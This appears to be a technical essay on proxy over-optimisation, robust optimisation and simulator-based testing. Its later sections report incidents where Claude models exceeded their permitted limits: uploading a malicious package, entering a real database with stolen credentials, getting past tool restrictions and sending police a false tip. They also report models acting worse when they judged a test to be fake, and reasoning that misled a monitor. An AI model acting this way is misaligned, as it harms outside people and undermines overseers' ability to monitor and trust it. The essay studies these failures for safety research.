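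Kim and colleagues' theory has the same limit. When the policy learns from a reward model's scores, their bound includes a term for the reward model's error, and this term does not shrink with more rounds or more data. They note that direct comparisons have a similar problem if the rater's preferences are wrong. Using expert raters does not always solve this problem. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate chatbot replies using shared criteria.

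A second measurement can expose the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that its developers improved over many versions, partly with reward models trained on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons scored by the user-traffic reward model, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. It won only 43.7 per cent under a reward model trained on internal traffic, and a live test showed that user engagement had fallen. The live test showed that the user-traffic model no longer predicted engagement, but it could not have shown whether engagement was good for users.

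Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a system safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still cause enormous harm there through a long series of small steps that nobody understood well enough to evaluate. If each of 10,000 decisions destroys 0.01 per cent of the remaining value, only 37 per cent is left at the end. Retraining would prevent this only if the feedback marked those decisions as mistakes.

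## How large a shift can robust training cover?

Retraining repairs a model after its data have changed. Designers can also prepare a model in advance, by training it to do acceptably well on every distribution within a chosen distance of their data. This is called distributionally robust optimisation. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of the data, $d$ for a measure of distance and $r$ for the radius. The designers then solve

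$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ d(P,P_0)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The inner step finds the distribution on which the model does worst, and the outer step looks for the model whose worst case is least bad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The method addresses the problem that the best decision for an estimated distribution can be a poor one for the true distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann list overfitting and the optimizer's curse among the names that different fields use for this problem.

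In the formula, the set of distributions is the same for every $\theta$. But an acting agent's distribution depends on its policy, so the radius has to be large enough to include the shift the agent itself causes.

### Three ways to measure a shift

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1 under the old distribution, and it equals the coverage coefficient minus 1:

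$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{P}{P_0}\right] \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\left(\frac{P}{P_0}-1\right)^2\right] = C-1$$

For a chi-squared radius $r$, Kuhn and colleagues give a simple bound:

$$\text{worst-case loss} \le \text{average loss} + \sqrt{r}\times\text{standard deviation of the loss}$$

When the radius is small and the loss is bounded, this also approximates the worst case well. The same holds for KL divergence with $\sqrt{2r}$ in place of $\sqrt{r}$. Robust training therefore favours models whose loss varies little from case to case.

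Consider the hospital whose new clinic had older patients. The model's error rate was 5 per cent for younger patients and 20 per cent for older ones, so it averaged 6.5 per cent in the records, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across patients. The clinic's chi-squared distance from the records is 1.78, whose square root is 1.33. The bound is therefore 6.5 + 1.33 × 4.5 = 12.5 per cent, which equals the clinic's error rate. With that radius, the hospital could have anticipated the problem without knowing which age group would grow.

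But if the records contain no older patients, neither kind of set includes the clinic at any radius, because both only reweight cases that the old distribution contains. A set based on Wasserstein distance can also include new cases. This distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a KL set centred on a finite sample cannot contain a continuous true distribution, whereas a Wasserstein set of the right size can contain it with high confidence.

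The worst case in a Wasserstein set is at most the average loss plus the radius times the steepest rate at which the loss can change. If the error rate rises by at most half a point per year of age, and the clinic's patients are 20 years older on average, the error rate rises by at most 10 points. But the designers have to know the steepest rate outside their data. The proxy $x$ for the objective $x - x^2/100$ has an error of $x^2/100$, which grows by at most 0.1 per unit between 0 and 5. If they assumed that this limit held everywhere, they would expect an error of at most about 20 at $x = 200$, but the actual error is 400.

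### How far does best-of-n move the distribution?

Best-of-$n$ sampling allows an exact comparison of these measures. OpenAI calculates the KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ policy from the base policy as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 nats for $n = 100$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper limit and that the true divergence can be far lower. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

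*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives limits for other measures. The chi-squared divergence is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or about 49 for $n = 100$.

The cap on the density ratio applies as well: best-of-100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before.

These limits differ greatly in how common a rare event could become. Suppose the base policy produces a certain kind of answer one time in a million. The table shows how often a policy could produce such an answer while staying within each limit for best-of-100.

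| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats | about 30% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 49 | 0.7% |
| No answer more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

KL divergence permits such a large increase because it uses the logarithm of the density ratio. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 30 per cent multiplies it by 300,000, but the natural logarithm of 300,000 is only 12.6, and KL divergence weights that by the event's new probability of 30 per cent.

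Two policies at the same KL distance can carry very different risks. In OpenAI's early work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples to move that far, and would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6 per cent. Another policy at 10 nats could raise it to 76 per cent.

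### When a KL penalty fails

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually reduce the proxy score by $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the base policy. They hope that the proxy will stay accurate if the model stays close to that policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

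The proof constructs a policy that very occasionally seeks enormous errors. Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1, so the average error is 1.5. Now let a new policy raise that probability to $10/t$ for one chosen value of $t$. The average error then rises above 16 in every row of the table.

| Threshold $t$ | Old chance of a larger error | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
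|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

These errors raise the policy's proxy score by about 15 while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. The true value of its answers need not improve. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, an equal rise would take about 150 nats of KL divergence, by a bound that Mroueh proved.

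The chi-squared divergence grows in the same table. By the bound from robust optimisation, a policy cannot raise the average error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so a rise of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 here. This bound protects only when the error has a finite standard deviation. If the error's tail is heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite, the chi-squared divergence needed for the same rise can also shrink to zero.

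Capping every density ratio, as best-of-$n$ does, limits the damage but does not make the search worthwhile. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why when true value and error are independent. If both are normally distributed, a very high proxy score usually comes from both high value and large error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, a very high score almost always comes from the error alone, and selecting harder eventually gives results no better than choosing at random.

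Current reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found mostly light-tailed scores, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1 per cent of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from its base model and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Their theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist close to the base policy, and training may well not find them.

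Light tails do not guarantee a good result, because over-optimisation also occurs with reward models that have them. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right except for mediocre options, worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2. An option that scores above 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error than one really worth that much. The average value of the selected options stays below 1 however high the required score is.

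### Chi-squared penalties in practice

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL one. If scores lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under each penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about

$$e^{R/\beta}\ \text{ with KL alone, and }\ 1 + R/\beta\ \text{ with chi-squared added}$$

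For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these are about 485 million and 21. The pessimistic best-of-N algorithm described earlier has a similar cap, because its formula is the exact solution for a pure chi-squared penalty.

One of their examples compares a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. A base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. With 1,000 training comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, a policy trained with the KL penalty and $\beta = 0.05$ gives the worthless rare answer 96 per cent of the time. A policy trained with the chi-squared penalty gives the safe answer 99 per cent of the time. A larger $\beta$ helps the KL policy, but even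 with the best $\beta$ its value is about 0.03 below that of the safe answer, compared with about 0.001 for a well-chosen chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues proved that the amount of data their method needs is proportional to the coverage coefficient of the policy it has to match. The guarantee holds even if other policies have poor coverage. They tested the method on summarising posts, using a small language model trained directly on comparisons. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a built-in KL penalty. The table gives the share of summaries that another language model preferred to a baseline.

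| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform almost equally well. The chi-squared version mainly helps when developers penalise too little or train too long, and its win rate still fell by 8.5 points after four passes.

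### Shifts multiply over a long task

In all these figures, a whole answer counts as one decision. Over many steps, the density ratios multiply, as they did for the hospital's patient histories. With a ratio of 2 at each step, the ratio for a 30-step run is $2^{30}$, which is more than a billion.

Smaller changes also accumulate. If an agent takes one action with a probability of 60 per cent instead of 50 at every step, the coverage coefficient is 1.04 for one step, 3.2 for 30 steps and about 129,000 for 300 steps. KL divergence adds across steps instead of multiplying, so it reaches only 6 nats after 300 steps and can make a very large shift look moderate.

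Robust Markov decision processes avoid the need for a radius this large. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the robust version, the designers replace each of these transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible ones, and the agent assumes the worst member of the set:

$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,V(s')\right]$$

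Here $V(s)$ is the total reward that the agent can count on from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent works out which states its own policy will lead to, so the sets need to cover only errors in the transition model. If that model is exactly right, the agent needs no safety margin, however different its states are from those in the records.

Kuhn and colleagues mention building the sets by including all the transition probabilities under which the observed data would have been sufficiently likely. Like the margins in pessimistic methods, such a set is almost unlimited for an untried action unless the designers make further assumptions. The reward $r$ in the formula may still be a proxy, and allowing for uncertainty about transitions does not protect against errors in the reward.

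Using a separate uncertainty set for each state and action allows the worst case to be calculated step by step, but the results can be very pessimistic. Suppose a robot earns 1 for completing a task of 100 steps and 0.2 for declining it. The designers estimate a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step but cannot rule out 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, the robot succeeds 37 per cent of the time, so it should try. If it assumes 3 per cent at every step, it expects to succeed less than 5 per cent of the time and declines. But if the designers know that at most 10 steps can have the higher failure rate, the worst case is a 30 per cent chance of success, so the robot should try.

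### Which part of the preference data might change?

Language-model researchers apply the same idea to human preferences. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, this closely resembles robust control, with shifts in preference data taking the place of shifts in transition probabilities. The methods differ in what they allow to vary:

- *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts a KL or Wasserstein set around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and preference labels.
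- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) varies only the prompts, and limits how much the probability of any group of prompts can change.
- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the labels. It argues that developers control the prompts and answers, whereas more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences.
- *TPO* (2026) uses separate sets for shifts between groups, between prompts and in preferences for a given prompt.

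Varying only the prompts during training can protect users whose questions were rare in the training data, but it does not cover the shift that over-optimisation causes, because that shift is in the answers. A KL set around the joint distribution of prompts and answers does cover shifts in the answers, but only towards answers the original data could have contained.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the choice of set, not just its radius, determines which shifts a method protects against. It also warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong, that a mathematical distance between answers may not match what people consider similar, and that caution can lower average performance.

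### A radius that leaves nothing to do

Critics have long complained that robust optimisation is too cautious, and strong optimisers make this problem much worse. Suppose a system errs on 1 per cent of the base policy's cases, and its designers want a guarantee that covers any shift as large as the one from best-of-100. If they measure the shift by chi-squared divergence, the radius is 49 and the worst-case error rate is 71 per cent. If they measure it by KL divergence, the radius is 3.6 nats and the worst-case error rate is 87 per cent. For best-of-200, the chi-squared radius is 99 and the worst-case error rate is 100 per cent. A system trained against that worst case would prefer any option with a known, modest result, such as refusing to answer.

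These worst cases matter in practice. In the earlier example where 1 per cent of answers were faulty but scored highest, best-of-100 returned a faulty answer 63 per cent of the time.

Designers can limit the optimiser with a chi-squared penalty instead of widening the set, but they then give up some of the benefit of optimising. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, Mroueh's bound limits the average gain to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence. The limit is 2.7 standard deviations at 3.6 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. A gain of two or three standard deviations may be enough for many tasks, but the limit rules out behaviour that the base policy almost never produces, which is often what people want from a more capable agent.

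The other reply is to narrow the set using knowledge about the problem, as with the robot that could face at most 10 dangerous steps. In the hospital example, the guarantee of 12.5 per cent assumed that the error rate within each age group would stay the same. If the set instead allows any individual record to gain weight, a chi-squared radius of 1.78 permits an error rate of 39 per cent, because the new population could include many more patients whom the model misdiagnoses, whatever their age.

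The narrower set is reasonable for a clinic, since patients do not choose where to go according to the model's mistakes. It is much harder to defend for an agent that searches for high proxy scores, because within any group of cases the agent moves towards those that the proxy overrates. This changes the group's error rate, so the relevant figure is closer to 39 per cent than to 12.5 per cent. Knowledge of how the world responds to actions, such as the physics of a robot arm, is a safer basis for narrowing the set, because the agent's search does not change the laws of physics.

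## Can a simulator replace the missing test?

An agent's search does not change the laws of physics, so designers who know those laws can write them into a simulator and let the agent practise there. The simulator computes each next state from the current state and the agent's action, so the agent meets the states its own policy produces, including those no expert would get into. A simulated crash does no damage, and the agent starts again.

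A simulator seems to restore what a holdout test needs. If designers freeze a driving policy and run it 10,000 times from independent starting conditions, the measured crash rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the policy's true crash rate in that simulator, with 95 per cent confidence. But this test doesn't measure the crash rate on the road. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes simulation as the cheapest source of experience in robotics, but notes that simulated motors, contacts, delays and camera images differ from real ones.

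### Small errors over a long run

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much such differences can matter. It compares the total reward that one policy $\pi$ earns in two worlds, here the simulator and reality. Suppose a run lasts $H$ steps and each step earns between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the chance per step that the two worlds lead to different next states even with the same luck, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. Then

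$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le H^2\varepsilon_\pi$$

The proof is almost the same as the one for Ross and Bagnell's bound on imitation learners, with a flawed simulator in place of a flawed learner.

With an error of 0.1 per cent, the simulated total can be off by 1 per cent of the maximum after 10 steps and by 10 per cent after 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time. Errors in the simulated reward do less damage because they only add up, so an error of 0.001 per step comes to at most 0.1 over 100 steps.

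The simple formula is too cautious when errors are large. With a 1 per cent error per step over 100 steps, it permits a gap of 100, which is no limit. But the simulated and real runs can diverge only once, and allowing for this reduces the worst case to about 37, as for the imitation learner that could not recover. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible version, in which doubling the error less than doubles the gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how designers train simulators, since better analysis won't shrink the gap.

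The difficulty is that $\varepsilon_\pi$ depends on a policy that does not exist when the designers check the simulator, so they can only compare the simulator with recordings of earlier behaviour. Suppose a warehouse simulator is perfect except that one shelf isn't solid. If the old policy touched that shelf in one recorded step out of 10,000, the measured error is 0.01 per cent, and the formula gives a gap of at most 1 point over 100 steps. But a policy trained in the simulator may learn that the shortest route goes through the shelf. It would then take that route on every run and get stuck in the real warehouse.

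One version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore has a second term, which measures how much the new policy differs from the one that gathered the data. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states a version without that term, but that version requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, which no set of recordings can establish. An active agent, such as the one trained with DreamerV3, can find the shelf and correct its model only by driving into the real shelf.

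### Policies that suit the sampled worlds

Designers seldom know a floor's exact friction or a load's exact mass, so they often train agents in many simulated worlds with different values. This introduces its own error, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call simulation optimisation bias.

Suppose a robot can walk cautiously, which scores 0.6 on any floor, or fast, which scores 1 on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one. Half of all floors are slippery, so the fast gait averages 0.5. The designers simulate three randomly sampled floors and keep the gait with the higher average score. Half the time, at least two of the three floors are rough, so the designers choose the fast gait. Averaged over all possible samples, the chosen gait scores 0.675 in simulation but only 0.55 on new floors.

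Write $J(\theta)$ for the true average reward of a policy with settings $\theta$, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ for its average over $n$ sampled worlds. The bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0$$

In the example, the gap is 0.675 − 0.6 = 0.075. It can't be negative, for the same reason that the disappointment in the optimizer's curse can't. Muratore and colleagues showed that the gap never grows when the designers add more worlds. In the example, it is below 0.001 with 100 floors. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the gap with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who has to choose the setting that gives the lowest flight without knowing which planet it is. With 30 sampled worlds, the best simulated result looks about 0.9 metres better than any setting can really achieve on average.

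Their algorithm uses fresh simulated worlds to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy, then trains several rivals on new sets of worlds and measures how much each rival outperforms the candidate in the rival's own worlds. If the difference might exceed a chosen limit, the algorithm starts again with more worlds. The rivals take up most of the computing and are never used outside the simulator.

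Muratore and colleagues then tried the policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that has to balance a pole. They ran each policy 40 times on the plate and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained in a single simulated world had solved both tasks in simulation, but they succeeded in only 2 trials on the real plate and none on the real cart. Policies trained on varied simulated worlds mostly succeeded without further training.

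Simulation optimisation bias is ordinary overfitting, with simulated worlds in place of examples, and testing on new samples works against it. Designers who freeze the fast gait and run it on 10,000 new simulated floors will find that it is worth about 0.5. But the same program generates the new floors, so if it has no wet floors or lets robots walk through shelves, the new floors will have the same flaw, however many there are.

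### Braking forces and fireballs

Optimisers have been finding flaws of this kind for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples from programs that improve designs by mutation and selection. In one example from the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These controllers received perfect scores for gentle braking, although such a force would destroy a real aircraft.

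Even an accurate simulator does not fix a flawed proxy, as another example shows. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over. The simulator computed the fall correctly, but average speed was a flawed measure of walking.

A simulator learned from data can contain many more errors than a hand-written one. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded random play in a game based on Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. They trained a network to predict the game, then trained an agent entirely on the network's predictions. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing.

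The network's temperature setting controlled how random its predictions were. The table shows average scores for agents trained at different temperatures. A player that acts at random survives 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Score inside the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

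At the lowest temperature, the agent came close to the maximum score of 2,100 in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. A fresh run inside the model would only have confirmed the high score. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's mistakes harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too difficult to learn well.

### Varying the simulator and penalising doubt

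Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the properties that designers are unsure about. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws new values for masses, friction, delays or lighting. A trick that works in one simulated world out of ten gets little reward on average, so training favours behaviour that works in most of them. Robust optimisation instead optimises for the worst world in the range.

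*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proved that, for a policy trained with domain randomization, the loss per step in the real world tends towards zero as the run gets longer. A policy with memory can use its first observations to identify which world it is in and then act accordingly. The result assumes that the real world is one of the simulated ones, and that these are finite in number or change smoothly with the simulator's settings.

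In practice, the range of randomisation matters a great deal. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, OpenAI widened the ranges automatically as its policy improved, and ended up with a robot hand that could handle a real Rubik's Cube. But randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. Engineers first had to build a better model of the motors, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Varying a simulated motor's strength does not help much if the simulator has the wrong equation for how the motor responds.

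Some methods use a little real data to choose the range. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of simulated worlds until simulated runs resemble recorded real ones. Other methods search for the distribution that makes the trained policy do best on the real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes this nested search as bilevel optimisation. These methods correct the simulator only in situations where somebody has run the robot.

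When the simulator is a learned model, designers can instead make the agent avoid the parts that the model knows little about. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains several networks to predict the next state and subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's error, which MOPO derives from the networks' predicted uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect the error could have on the return, the penalised return in the simulator is a lower bound on the policy's real return. This follows from the simulation lemma, which writes the gap between simulated and real return as a sum of errors along the policy's path. The penalty at each step offsets the error at that step.

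*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) ends a simulated run with a very low reward whenever the networks disagree by more than a threshold, so the agent learns to stay where they agree. In the warehouse, either method might keep the robot away from the shelf that isn't solid if the networks had been trained on too few collisions to agree about it. If they had all learned the same mistake, as in Khan and Šiljak's experiment with the slippery floor, neither method would detect the problem.

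### Video models that score robots

Robotics researchers now also use learned simulators as tests, to avoid thousands of slow trials on real hardware. The simulator is a video model that takes a camera image and a robot's next movements and generates the frames that should follow. A second AI model watches the video and judges whether the robot completed its task.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model ranked policies in the same order as real trials did. The model reproduced the movements of robot arms well but had trouble with realistic contact between arms and objects. Results improved quickly after that. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' simulated scores and their scores on a leaderboard of real trials. The simulations took a total of 100 hours of high-end chip time. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports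 a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 sessions.

A correlation shows whether better policies get higher scores, but not whether the scores are right. If a video model added 20 points to every policy's real success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. The known errors tend to be optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made the tasks easier than they really were, although the comparison included only five real runs for each policy and task.

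*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the bias by comparing video models with a conventional physics simulator. The older video models often showed a robot completing a task after failing to grasp the object. The fitted line for these models implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would score about 18 per cent. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points and had almost no overall bias. Because the comparison was with another simulator, the result does not establish how well the model predicts success on real robots.

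These tests are easier than the job a simulator would have to do for an optimising agent. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue*, the video models received complete sequences of actions. The policies did not react to the generated frames, so a mistake in one frame could not lead a policy into a state it would not otherwise have reached. *RoboWorld* let its policies choose actions inside the model, which is a harder test.

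However, nobody had trained the eight policies to score well in that model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A correlation of 0.99 across ordinary policies is useful for choosing among them. It resembles a reward model's low error on the base policy's answers, which did not prevent best-of-N sampling from selecting faulty ones.

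*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a good evaluator should preserve the ranking, success rates and risks seen in the real world. The published correlations are mostly evidence about ranking.

### Tests that reached the real internet

An AI agent built on a language model works with files, websites and messages, so its simulators imitate these. Developers set up a sealed network with imitation servers, or have another language model write the web pages and emails that the agent receives. The agent's failures are harmless only if its actions cannot affect anything outside the simulator.

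In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described four incidents in which a configuration error left a practice network connected to the internet. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on the network and was told that it had no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

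The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts less dramatic cases, from a wider range of work, into four kinds. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little harm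 and were much less severe than the four security incidents.

The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model sent a made-up tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police website had marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

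Anthropic attributed most of these actions to persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it moved some evaluations offline. These measures protect outsiders, but an agent whose job is to use the internet then has to be tested on an imitation of it.

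### When the agent can tell that it is a test

A simulation can be accurate enough for the agent's task and still contain clues that it is a simulation, such as messages that read as if a language model wrote them. The agent's actions can depend on everything it observes, so it can behave differently when those clues are present.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 5 per cent of the tasks it believes to be real and in none of those it believes to be tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate over 10,000 tests will be about 0.5 per cent. With the usual margin of 1.4 points, the designers will conclude that the true rate is below 2 per cent, although the rate in use is 5 per cent. If they knew which tests the agent had recognised, they could correct the figure by counting only the others. If it recognises all of them, they cannot make this correction because no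 tests are left to count.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations and behave better in them, but its own security incidents suggest that recognition can also make models behave worse. Afterwards, it rebuilt the hidden-data exercise with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had written in its reasoning that the situation was fake in some way.

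In the simulated exercise, that conclusion was correct. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that would attack real systems from one that attacks only systems it correctly believes are simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real use. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to the problem. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, so they may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

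A model's statements about its surroundings are not a dependable guide either. During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its behavior. The researchers later replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown outputs from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify them as coming from real systems.

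The written reasoning also misled a monitoring system, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50 per cent when it could not.

Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one to its standard tests, but expects that other gaps remain. In addition to testing before release, it has built monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

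## What can be inferred about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 independent trial runs, in a simulator or in limited use, without causing a disaster. This doesn't mean its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $pn$ is about 3. With 95 per cent confidence, then,

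$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. This is much tighter than the general margin of 1.4 percentage points, but a billion uses at that rate would include 300,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the designers would need three billion clean runs. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release because so many people use language models.

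The bound also stops holding if later use differs from the trials. Best-of-100 sampling can make an outcome up to 100 times as likely, which raises the bound from 0.03 to 3 per cent. Over a series of choices these factors multiply, so the bound can soon exceed 100 per cent.

### Near misses and fault trees

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident from the events that precede it. If the 10,000 runs included 20 near misses, and one near miss in 100 turns into a disaster, the disaster rate is about one in 50,000. That is 15 times lower than the upper bound the rule of three gives for the same runs. But if the disaster has never happened, there is no record from which to calculate the one-in-100 figure. Developers also tend to train systems not to repeat their near misses. If the training removes the warning signs but not their cause, the number of near misses falls while the risk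 of disaster stays the same.

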